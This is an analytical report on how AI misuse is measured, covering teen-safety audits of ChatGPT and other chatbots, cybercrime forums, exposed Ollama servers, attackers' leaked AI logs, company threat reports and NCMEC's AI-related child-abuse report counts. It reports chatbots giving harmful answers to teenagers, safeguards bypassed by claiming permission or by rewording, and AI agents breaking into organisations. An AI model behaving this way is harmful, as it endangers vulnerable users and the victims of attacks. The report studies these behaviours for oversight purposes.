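CCDH also reports that 36 of the 60 prompts produced at least one harmful answer through the API. All 638 harmful answers must therefore have come from those 36 prompts:

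| Prompts | Answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 36 with at least one harmful answer | 720 | 638 (89%) |
| 24 with none in 20 tries | 480 | 0 |

ChatGPT was fairly consistent, so the repeats added little information. If the 1,200 answers were independent, the sampling error would be about three percentage points either way. But what mostly decided the outcome was the prompt, and there were only 60 of those. If each of the 36 prompts had the same 89% rate, the standard deviation between prompts would be 0.43, and the margin would be

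$$1.96 \times \frac{0.43}{\sqrt{60}} \approx 0.11$$

The margin of error is 11 percentage points either way, and even that figure assumes the prompts were a random sample of everything vulnerable teenagers ask. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, drawing on earlier research and online forums. Some are requests no chatbot should fulfil for a child, while others are questions a health website might answer, such as whether steroids make people taller.

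The 53% also doesn't measure how ChatGPT treats accounts registered to 13-year-olds, because it comes from API requests, not from the three teenagers' accounts. Only one of the 60 prompts states an age, though several mention school or parents. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's summary of the findings, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), nevertheless describes this larger test as repeating "each test 20 times using the API".

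### The API and the app

Companies can object that ordinary users never use the API. In this case, testing through the API made ChatGPT look safer than testing in the app did. A single try through the API produced harmful answers to about 32 of the 60 prompts on average, while the conversations in the app produced harmful answers to 45.

CCDH suggests that hidden instructions in the app may make ChatGPT more willing to comply. The conversations could also explain the gap, since each prompt in the app came after others on the same theme, while the API received it with no earlier conversation. The testers may also have gotten some of the 45 answers only by pushing back against a refusal.

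Other products' apps could be stricter than their APIs, because an app can have filters that the API lacks. A model can also behave differently across services run by the same company. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) covers tests of Grok's iPhone app, its website and its public account on X, using accounts for ages 13 to 17. The testers found that the public account had weaker content rules than the app. On 15 January, after X announced its restrictions, they could still get revealing deepfakes from Grok with a free account. This shows that Grok would still produce such images, but an auditor needs a count of attempts to calculate how often it did so.

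### ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, classifiers and interface features for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, had just finished testing ChatGPT on teen accounts, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch. Its paper, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after.

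For the mental health part, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts called for a referral to help. Testers then checked what ChatGPT offered in response to those 201:

| ChatGPT's answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any resource (a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical resource) | 77% | 74% |
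| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the 74% referral rate. This rate doesn't measure how often ChatGPT complied with dangerous requests, because an answer can refuse such a request and still fail to mention where to get help. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, notes that ChatGPT generally didn't give instructions for suicide or self-harm in these tests.

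This audit has two advantages over *Fake Friend*. Whether an answer names a hotline is easier to judge than whether it is harmful, so it matters less that the institute didn't measure agreement between its graders. The audit also included prompts that called for no referral, including 30 about ADHD. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of those 30. Without such prompts, a chatbot that recommended a hotline in every answer would get a perfect score. CCDH counted only harmful answers, so a chatbot that refused every prompt would have gotten a perfect score in its test.

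The comparison over time is weaker. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The drop in hotline referrals is less likely to be chance, but the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen mode may not be the cause.

### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI told Fried that the tests didn't reflect how its safeguards work in practice. It said its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period.

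Both sides could be right. Suppose teenagers sent 10,000 messages that called for a hotline in July and 20,000 in September, after school had started. At the institute's rates, ChatGPT would have named a hotline 3,300 times in July and 4,600 times in September, an increase of 39%, even though each teenager in crisis would have been less likely to see one. Only OpenAI has the message counts needed to check this.

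The two sides also disagreed about alerts to parents. The institute created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers then explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in sessions lasting from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours. The institute checked and found that only some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, but it stood by its interpretation.

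How much this matters depends on how many valid tests remain. If each conversation triggers an alert with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each conversation independently triggers an alert with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no alert in 12 valid conversations falls below 5% once *p* exceeds 22%, or 39% with only six conversations. Even six conversations without an alert would be good evidence against a system that usually works, but not against one that works a third of the time.

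The institute did receive four alerts in its wider testing, all on accounts that had sent many prompts about mental health over a longer period. It suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a single message is. If so, tests with new accounts will tend to underestimate how often alerts reach the parents of long-standing users who often discuss mental health.

Testers also used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to see whether ChatGPT would recognise a child. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, some of which stated that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers but never switched to the teen mode. OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The test was too short to show that the prediction fails, but it showed that a child who states their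 age may wait at least a week for the full protections.

### From a compliance rate to an amount of misuse

A chatbot that fulfils 50% of requests for some kind of harmful content gives 50 harmful answers if 100 people each ask once, and 500,000 if a million do. An audit would give the same result in both cases, because it counts only the auditor's own requests.

Knowing the number of real requests still wouldn't be enough, because real users may ask for different things:

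$$\text{real compliance rate} = \sum_i (\text{share of requests of type } i) \times (\text{compliance rate for type } i)$$

The results of *Fake Friend* show how much the rate of harmful answers depends on the mix of requests. With no change in the model, the rate would be about 80% if 90% of real requests resembled the 36 prompts that produced harmful answers, and about 9% if only 10% did.

Wording has a similar effect. In July, Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a group that works against terrorists' use of the internet, launched a benchmark of 27 AI models. The group graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests about terrorism. The models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the user made the same request but claimed it was for research. The overall compliance rate for real users would depend on how many of them offer an excuse.

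An average over the 27 models also gives each one equal weight, although one may have millions of users and another hardly any. With about 90 answers per model, each model's rate has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so models with similar scores could easily swap places if the test were repeated.

A very high compliance rate can mislead readers about how common misuse is. For *Killer Apps* (2026), CCDH's testers posed as people planning violent attacks. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Perplexity assisted them in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. These alarming results would be the same even if nobody had ever planned an attack with either chatbot. Evidence of real plots has to come from other sources, such as Tech Against Terrorism's tracker, which lists more than 30 public cases involving AI.

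### Persistence and long conversations

A real user who gets a refusal can try again, but repeating the same words often wouldn't help. In *Fake Friend*, 24 of the prompts never produced a harmful answer in 20 tries. If every prompt had a 53% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try, three tries would produce at least one about 90% of the time.

Rewording a request does much more to elicit harmful responses. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a new test of ChatGPT by the "Center for Countering Digital Harm", evidently CCDH, since the article credits it with *Fake Friend*. The test found that 41% of responses were harmful, and that simple bypass techniques raised the share to 82%. Someone who gives up after a refusal would experience something closer to the 41% rate, and a determined user something closer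 to 82%.

Testing single answers can also miss problems that appear only in long conversations. Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots often gave appropriate, scripted responses to clear mental health prompts in brief exchanges, but their safeguards weakened as conversations continued. Testing long conversations is more realistic but harder to standardise, because each answer changes what the tester says next. A tester who follows a script may ignore the chatbot's replies, while one who improvises may push harder than most users would.

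An audit with single prompts may understate what a persistent person could obtain. It may also overstate the average compliance rate if most real requests are milder or clumsier than the auditor's, so its result is not always a minimum for real misuse.

### When the model changes

Google and OpenAI responded to *Killer Apps* by saying they had introduced new models since the tests, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Companies can give this reply to almost any audit because they update their models often. They are right that an old compliance rate shouldn't be treated as current, but a newer model isn't necessarily safer.

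For example, CCDH's slides on its own retest, available from the EU site Better Internet for Kids (2026), report harmful content in 53% of responses from GPT-5, compared with 43% from GPT-4. These side-by-side figures suggest that the newer model did worse, whereas comparing only the GPT-5 figure with the 53% in *Fake Friend* would suggest no change. The 41% from November 2026 likewise doesn't establish that ChatGPT has improved, because the prompts may have been easier.

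If an auditor sends the same prompts to each new model, a company could train its model to refuse those particular prompts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* warns that companies can improve their scores on a benchmark without eliminating the underlying harms. CCDH published all 60 of its prompts, which lets other people repeat the test but also lets OpenAI prepare for it. An auditor could instead publish half of the prompts and keep the other half secret. If a new model improved only on the published half, that would suggest the company had trained it to handle those prompts without fixing the wider problem.

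The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, and shows them its findings before publication. It says the companies have no control over the results. The advance review improved the ChatGPT audit by revealing the three-hour linking delay, which OpenAI then added to its help pages.

### Terms of service and a safe harbour

Auditors often have to do things that a provider's rules forbid. *Fake Friend* quotes OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibit using the company's services to "promote suicide or self-harm" and warn that breaking the rules may lead to action against an account. A tester who asks for such material could lose access halfway through a study, even if the purpose is research. Creating another account to finish the work might break the rules again.

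OpenAI took no action against the three teenagers' accounts, which CCDH treats as evidence that the company doesn't enforce its policies. Three accounts are too few to show how often it enforces them. But enforcement matters for interpreting compliance rates, because if a company closes an account after three dangerous requests, the user can't get through a list of 20, and an audit that counts only answers will miss this safeguard.

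Auditors may also worry about lawsuits. Musk's 2023 case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) concerned data from X, not a chatbot test, but it showed that a company's owner might sue over unwelcome research.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments to people who test their systems in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for avoiding harm and disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect their accounts from suspension, which could stop a study even without a lawsuit.

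A criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies, such as universities, could vet researchers in advance, and that people who lose their accounts should have a proper way to appeal. Vetting would make abuse harder, but if the company knew which accounts belonged to testers, it could give them safer answers than everyone else. It would be better if only the independent body knew.

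An appeals process avoids that problem and still lets the auditor test the company's suspensions. The auditor could record how many requests each account made before the company closed it, then appeal to get it back. Appeals take time, which matters when a company may replace the model before the appeal is over.

Companies have long made similar promises to people who look for security flaws, but a promise limited to security might not protect someone who tests whether a chatbot will give a child dangerous advice. Such a promise is also less useful if the company alone decides whether a tester acted in good faith, especially for researchers whose results would embarrass the company.

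## Cybercrime: forums, exposed servers and company threat reports

Researchers can test whether a chatbot will help write a scam email, but the test doesn't show whether criminals ask for that help. To learn what criminals do, researchers read their forums, scan the internet for AI models on unprotected computers, and study files that attackers have exposed by mistake. AI companies also publish reports on the groups they have banned.

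Forum members seem to use AI mostly for spam and small frauds, while AI companies report its use in espionage and in thefts of millions of records.

### What criminals write on forums

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge database of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for threads containing words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They kept the 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

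That count probably includes many threads that aren't about AI. Before the researchers applied the date limit, their search found 808,526 threads, and about seven in eight were older than ChatGPT. Few of those older threads can have been about chatbots, so words like "model" and "prompt" must match many unrelated threads, and presumably still did after 2022.

The researchers drew three samples to read closely. They chose 300 threads at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics that a statistical model had identified. An AI model picked a third sample of 2,603 threads as relevant to "vibe coding", writing software by describing it to an AI in ordinary language. Two researchers read these threads and grouped what they found into themes, and one of them later read more than 20,000 other discussions.

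The AI model labelled 1.9% of the 97,895 threads as about someone's own vibe coding and 97.3% as "other". Neither figure measures how common AI use is. Hughes and colleagues found that about a fifth of the threads the model picked were irrelevant and that its specific labels were almost always wrong. They warn that the model's selection would have been "wholly misleading" by itself, because the random samples contained more common uses of AI that the model had missed entirely.

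The researchers found plenty of interest in AI but little success in using it for hacking. Forum members mainly used it to fill websites with text to earn advertising money, to run social media bots, and to help with romance scams. Some sold sexual images, and one seller in 2023 offered AI nudes of "any girl" for $1 each, or 90 for $75. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new security flaw. Many members did get help with ordinary programming, but most of them could already code. Beginners got more out of ready-made scripts.

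Two experienced readers ranked these uses by judgement, not by counting cases, so the ranking can't support a claim that, say, romance scams are five times as common as AI-assisted hacking.

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of nude images over time, which would be easy to do. If safeguards on mainstream image generators work, people have to pay someone with the skill to get around them, and the price should stay high. But even with working safeguards, the price could fall if more sellers enter the market, so a researcher would need to track the number of sellers too.

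The case for a modest impact depends partly on what the forums don't contain. The researchers argue that if AI gave hackers a large advantage, members would be selling tools and guides for it, as they did with earlier innovations. That's reasonable, but elsewhere in the paper they interpret a lack of discussion the opposite way. Posts about AI-written web articles peaked early and then declined, and they think this may be because the methods worked and people had less to ask. Less discussion could therefore mean that a technique failed or that it became routine. People with a profitable method also have a reason not to advertise it.

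The researchers later extended the study to 10 July 2026 and found that, from January, forum members had adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. They still used it mostly for generic programming, and many complained that they couldn't make money from what they built.

This update is weaker evidence than the main study because its sample is close to the kind the researchers had warned against. The AI model had selected 548 of the 575 threads they read, so only 27 came solely from the other two samples.

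The number of threads doesn't establish a trend either. The extended collection has 175,290 threads, so if all the additional ones were new, the monthly average rose from about 2,600 to 11,000. But the total could also have grown because the database added forums or older threads.

### Models that nobody logs

When someone runs an open-weight model at home, no company logs its use, so outsiders can observe that use directly only if they can reach the computer. Many owners accidentally allow this. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, doesn't require a password, and changing one setting can expose it to the whole internet. A scanner can then connect to the computer and get a list of its models.

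SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a survey of this kind, in which the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found 175,108 computers running Ollama in 130 countries over 293 days. According to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management, the researchers could see system prompts (the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave) for roughly a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity such as fraud, hacking or harassment. On at least 201 computers, standardised instructions explicitly removed the model's safeguards.

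The 7.5% measures how people have set up their models. The scan doesn't record requests, so it can't show what people use the models for. A novelist and a blackmailer could both use the same "uncensored" instructions, and a fraudster could get usable scam letters from a model with an innocent system prompt. The researchers saw harmful prompts in just under 2% of all the models, but the prompts in three quarters of the models were hidden, and nobody knows what those contain.

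The sampling frame is a bigger problem. Competent criminals have good reason to keep strangers off their servers, so the survey probably misses many of the people most useful to measure. It covers careless owners well, but most of them may be hobbyists and small businesses.

The total of 175,108 also overstates how many models are exposed at any one time. SentinelLABS saw 36% of the computers only once. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026, *Ollama in the Wild*) scanned the internet every day for a year and found 152,137 addresses in total, but only 13,254 on an average day. A running total keeps growing even if the number online stays the same, and a home computer can be counted twice if its internet address changes.

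Any estimate of the number of harmful models depends heavily on which total we use. Applying the quarter and the 7.5% to all 175,108 computers gives about 3,300 with visibly harmful prompts, while applying them to the daily average gives about 250.

Daily counts also measure growth better. In Xu and colleagues' data, the number of exposed addresses peaked in April 2025 and fell by about a third by July, but in February 2026 it was still 53% higher than a year earlier. Their scans checked only port 11434, the numbered channel that Ollama normally uses. An earlier scan, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found over 25% of Ollama installations on other ports. If that share still holds, the true daily average would be closer to 17,700.

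Researchers can also set up decoy servers that look like exposed models and record the requests they receive. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys for 84 days in the summer of 2026. The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Nearly 80% of the requests were only for information about the software or its models. Of the 56,063 requests meant for a model, more than half were simple sums, and only 19, or 0.03%, were what the researchers call toxic, such as a request for instructions for making an illegal drug.

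The decoy results don't show that criminals rarely use other people's models for harm. The decoys had no AI model behind them and gave canned answers, so a fraudster who tried a few test questions would probably have noticed and left. One address sent at least 63,690 requests, over a fifth of the total, so the percentages largely reflect the activity of a few automated programs. The decoys are better evidence that strangers find exposed servers and try to exploit them. Some visitors tried to install models with their safeguards removed, and others tried to steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency.

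### Files that attackers left behind

Investigators who find a piece of malware usually can't tell whether AI helped to write it. Cisco Talos' *Spy vs. spy*, from the security research group of the technology company Cisco, reports that the great majority of AI's benefits to attackers are similarly hard to detect. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, analyzes more informative material. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex save logs of the user's prompts on the user's own computer, and Talos had collected many of these logs from attackers, along with the instruction files the attackers had written for their AI tools.

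Talos researchers found attackers' AI chat logs that the attackers had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

These logs can show a person moving from one model to another, which no provider's own logs can do. In one case, a mainstream model refused to help someone look for weaknesses in cryptocurrency apps. The person switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. In the first provider's records, the refusal might look like a successful safeguard.

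More skilled people achieved much more with AI. One beginner, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs, got an AI model to write attack software but then struggled to fix it because the model had started to object. A French-speaking operator with moderate skills used AI to build a system for stealing passwords and other credentials. The system's target list had 9,180 computers, and the recovered files contained material from 54 of them (0.6%). More capable operators had set up AI agents that broke into organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, without a person directing each step.

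Even a complete log may not be enough to tell whether something was AI misuse. Talos found an operation that had hijacked hundreds of computers to mine cryptocurrency. Its operator used AI constantly to manage servers, but the recovered conversations contain no link between the AI and the mining software. Whether this counts as AI-enabled crime depends on the definition. Other logs came from people looking for security flaws in companies' systems. Such people can make much the same requests whether their intentions are honest or not, and at least one of them appeared to be a legitimate researcher working for a reward.

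Cisco Talos reports that most actors got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming to have permission. This doesn't establish a compliance rate, because Talos calls its collection "significant" without giving its size, and the collection contains only people who made a mistake with their own security. It leaves out people who gave up after a refusal on the first day, since they would have had no criminal project to expose.

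### What the companies choose to publish

Companies' threat reports draw on their own usage logs and contain details that nobody else has. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, propaganda and weapons cases. The hacking cases include a group linked to Russian espionage, a ring that stole companies' data for ransom, and a lone activist who attacked European political parties.

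Companies choose which cases to make public, apart from any incidents the law requires them to report. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Its finding that AI directly carried out or coordinated a majority of the operations in the report may therefore not hold for misuse in general. If someone had only asked Claude to fix a spelling mistake in a scam email, the case would have had little chance of being included.

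OpenAI publishes smaller reports more often, on varied subjects. In August 2026 it described a scam operation in the Cambodian city of Poipet that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and scams involving bogus police, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, covers one Russian and one Iranian propaganda campaign. This difference in subject does not show that criminals moved from fraud to propaganda between the two reports.

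AI may also have played a small part in a published case, a Russian campaign that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by local employees who didn't know who they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

Like a count of banned accounts, a list of cases has no denominator and so gives no rate. It doesn't give a trend either, because the length of the list depends on three things at once:

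$$\text{published cases} = \text{operations} \times \text{share detected} \times \text{share published}$$

A company's threat report can list more cases even when misuse has fallen. Suppose 1,000 criminal operations use a chatbot in one year, and the company detects 2% of them and publishes half of those. Its report will contain 10 cases. If there are only 500 operations the next year, but a larger team detects 8% of them and again publishes half, the report will contain 20 cases.

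Even the number of operations is hard to count. Anthropic describes attackers who stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude, and ran their attacks on the victims' accounts. The activist's campaign ran this way for a month. The company's records list such requests under the victims' names, so one attacker can look like many. Criminals also spread their work across providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the company was increasingly finding groups that appeared to use several AI models. Two companies could both report the same group, or both miss it because each sees too little of its activity.

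Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most powerful models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and points to their extra safeguards. The safeguards may well be the reason, but one would also expect few cases if these models handled only a small share of requests or if criminals had less access to them. Anthropic could test this by comparing cases per million requests across its models.

### Do the forums and the company reports conflict?

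Most of the evidence is compatible, because thousands of small-time fraudsters and a few dozen serious hacking groups can use AI at the same time. The sources disagree about how much skill attackers still need. Anthropic writes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", but Hughes and colleagues found that AI had not significantly lowered the barrier for beginners.

The sources differ in when they looked, whom they covered and how a case came to light:

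| Source | Period | Who it covers | How a case comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to December 2025, with an update to July 2026 | Members of forums that anyone can join | Someone writes about it |
| Cisco Talos | Published August 2026 | Attackers who exposed their own files | A security mistake |
| Anthropic | December 2025 to August 2026 | Claude users, including suspected state groups | The company detects it and chooses to publish it |

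Dates explain only some of the difference. The main forum sample ends just as the period Anthropic covers begins, and AI coding tools improved a great deal in 2026. But the forum update covers most of the same months as Anthropic and still found no major disruption, though its sample is poor. Anthropic had also already described a largely autonomous hacking campaign in November 2025, before the main forum sample ended.

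The choice of actors explains more of the difference. Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out state hackers and organised crime groups, who feature in much of Anthropic's report. Even some of the less established attackers in that report weren't beginners. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations were computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. Cases like this show that AI can make a small, fairly skilled team much more productive, but not that it can do the same for someone who has never written a program.

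The activist is a better example for Anthropic's side, since the company says AI turned this low-level attacker into a serious threat. But a record of what someone did with Claude doesn't show what they could have done without it. Measuring that would require knowing what the same person, or similar people, had managed before.

The forum researchers probably missed such operations because the people behind them don't discuss their work on open forums. Bad luck in sampling is an unlikely explanation. If one in every 1,000 discussions had described such an operation, the researcher who read more than 20,000 discussions would have come across about 20 that did.

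Forums and company threat reports also differ because companies detect some kinds of misuse more easily than others. A scammer's request for help with a web page looks like any other web design job, so a company may never notice it, and the case would be too dull to publish if it did. The company is much more likely to detect and report an attempt to break into a government network. Forums have the opposite bias, because members risk far less by complaining about a buggy website than by describing a break-in.

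In its 2025 report, OpenAI found attackers using AI to make their existing work more efficient "rather than building new workflows around AI". Hughes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the forums.

Talos's logs provide some independent support for both Anthropic's claim that people other than state hackers now run highly automated attacks and the forum finding that beginners get limited results. Together, the three sources suggest that AI helps people with some skill far more than people with none, but none of them can establish how many people are in each group.

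Talos and the forum researchers disagree, however, about how well safeguards work. Forum members complained from late 2024 that jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) had become hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards slow criminals down, but Talos found that simply claiming to have permission was often enough to get past them.

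Both findings could result from who ends up in the sample. People tend to ask a forum for help when they are stuck, so the forums contain a lot of failures. The files Talos found belong to people who got far enough to build something. A provider could measure the success rate properly by taking everyone who asked its model for such help in a given month, including those who gave up, and counting how many got what they wanted.

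## What 1.5 million AI-related child-abuse reports contained

Companies choose which hacking cases to publish, but US law requires them to report any suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they find to the CyberTipline, run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). In 2025 NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI, up from 67,000 the year before. Most of the increase came from one company's automatic scans, and almost none of the files it flagged were abuse material.

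### Who has to report, and what a report is

According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, a US company must report to the CyberTipline if it becomes aware of suspected CSAM, online enticement of a child or child sex trafficking on its services. Foreign companies can register voluntarily, and the public can also send reports. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, 99% of them from companies. Just over 300 companies sent at least one report, and five sent more than three quarters of the total.

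A report is a tip, so it doesn't correspond to one crime, image or victim. It can contain many files, and several companies can report the same picture. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted in 2025 were unique, and images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC. The End OSEAC Coalition, which campaigns for a US child-safety bill, was therefore wrong to write that each of 21 million reports "represents a real child".

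Companies largely decide how much detail to include in their reports. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives police enough information to act on, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. It classes reports with too little information as "informational".

The reporting form has a single checkbox for "Generative AI". According to NCMEC's technical documentation, ticking it means that a file is believed to contain AI-generated content. But companies tick it for several other reasons, as Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University and her colleagues learned by interviewing companies and NCMEC. Pfefferkorn lists some of them in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. A user may have typed a request for abuse images or uploaded an existing image to a chatbot, or the company may have found an old photo in the data it collected to train a model. Companies can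 explain what they mean in a free-text box on the form, but they don't have to.

### From 4,700 reports to 1.5 million

NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. In Senate testimony for NCMEC, Coffren (2025) put the increase from 2023 to 2024 at 1,325%. But 2023 is a poor baseline, because NCMEC didn't add the option to flag files as AI-generated until October of that year.

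An early version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page breaks down the 2025 total:

| What the reports concerned | Reports | Share of 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions from Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million | 73% |
| CSAM that companies said they had found in training data | 12,000+ | 0.8% |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ | 0.5% |
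| Users attempting to generate it by uploading a file and using text prompts | 30,000+ | 2% |
| Users using AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, without text prompts | 145,000+ | 10% |
| Other uses of AI, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ | 0.2% |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell how anyone had used it | 133,000+ | 9% |

These categories add up to about 1.43 million, some 70,000 short of the total. In a later version of the page, NCMEC raised the last category to more than 200,000, which closes the gap. NCMEC doesn't explain the change, but it may have added reports that it hadn't previously assigned to any category.

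Only about 7,000 reports, or one in 200, clearly concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. The true number could be much higher, about 350,000 if every report in the two vaguest categories also involved such material.

NCMEC's annual report gives a figure in between, of more than 182,000 reports that involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. This is the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000, so four fifths of it comes from the last category, whose meaning is unclear. "Engaging" with a file might mean only that someone uploaded an existing abuse photo to a chatbot. These users may have written no prompt, or the companies may have left the prompts out of their reports.

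The second explanation probably accounts for some of them. xAI, the maker of Grok, sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025, almost all of which must predate the craze for digitally undressing people on X. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), xAI added image prompts to its reports only after the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, opened an inquiry in April 2026.

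### A million matches and 4,376 real cases

Amazon's reports came from checking pictures and videos from the public web before using them to train its AI models. Its software compared each file's hash, a short code used to identify the file, with the hashes of known abuse images. Some hashing methods give similar codes to similar pictures, so a scanner can recognise a copy that someone has cropped or shrunk. The operator decides how close a match has to be, and Amazon chose a loose threshold, which catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures.

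People at Amazon later reviewed the 1,098,047 matches it had reported in 2025. In a letter to Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that 4,376 were CSAM, so the scan's precision was 0.4%. The company retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

The scan may have been quite accurate, but real cases were so rare that false alarms outnumbered them by 250 to 1. Amazon says it checked billions of files. If it checked two billion, it wrongly flagged about one harmless file in 1,800, a specificity of 99.95%.

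NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports included neither the file nor its hash. NCMEC therefore couldn't have found the false alarms by reading the reports, and outsiders still can't verify Amazon's 99.6% figure. Police couldn't use the reports either. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company had designed its system not to keep information about the content or the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

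Amazon's scans may have inflated the 2024 figure too. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year. If the 67,000 includes all of them, everyone else sent about 36,000, and the increase from 2023 was less than eightfold rather than fourteenfold. In its own published figures for 2024, Amazon attributed 30,744 reported items to checking data for its language models and to hosting models, which suggests where its reports came from.

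### How the press and politicians misread the count

The misunderstanding began in July 2025, when the New York Times reported, under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet", that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* recounts that the newspaper corrected the story a day later to say that the reports covered both AI-generated material and attempts to create it. The correction was still wrong about the 380,000 reports (78%) that came from Amazon.

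NCMEC could have cleared this up, but in a blog post that autumn it called the increase "alarming" and gave no breakdown. A press release for a Senate bill cited the New York Times story as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading fast.

OpenAI sent the second-most reports, 75,000 of the 485,000. That matches the company's own total of CSAM reports for those six months, so NCMEC's count of AI-related reports seems to have included every report OpenAI sent, whatever the user had done.

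In January 2026, Bloomberg published an investigation, carried by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, and that its scanner had matched files against known images of real victims. It also acknowledged a high percentage of false positives. Pfefferkorn at first wrote that all 380,000 reports were matches to known CSAM, then added in an update that many might not involve CSAM at all. Amazon's letter in April established that almost none of them did. Within nine months, the public explanation of these reports had changed from AI-made images to photos of real victims, and then to false positives.

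Pfefferkorn's correction also went too far in one respect. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon arrived in "really, really small volumes". Pfefferkorn took this to mean that few reports concerned AI-generated CSAM and that there had never been a massive increase. But NCMEC's breakdown two months later put the reports from everyone other than Amazon at 330,000 to 400,000, five or six times the total for 2024. McNulty may have meant only reports about training data, the subject of the article. The breakdown supports a large rise in AI-related reports from other companies, but it doesn't establish how many of them involved AI-made images.

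### What Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to change

Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to correct the public misunderstanding and to replace the single checkbox with options for AI's role. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year overhaul that would allow more detailed reports. It added that even the best form depends on what companies enter, and said of Amazon, "They choose not to give detail". NCMEC had learned about the false positives only the week before.

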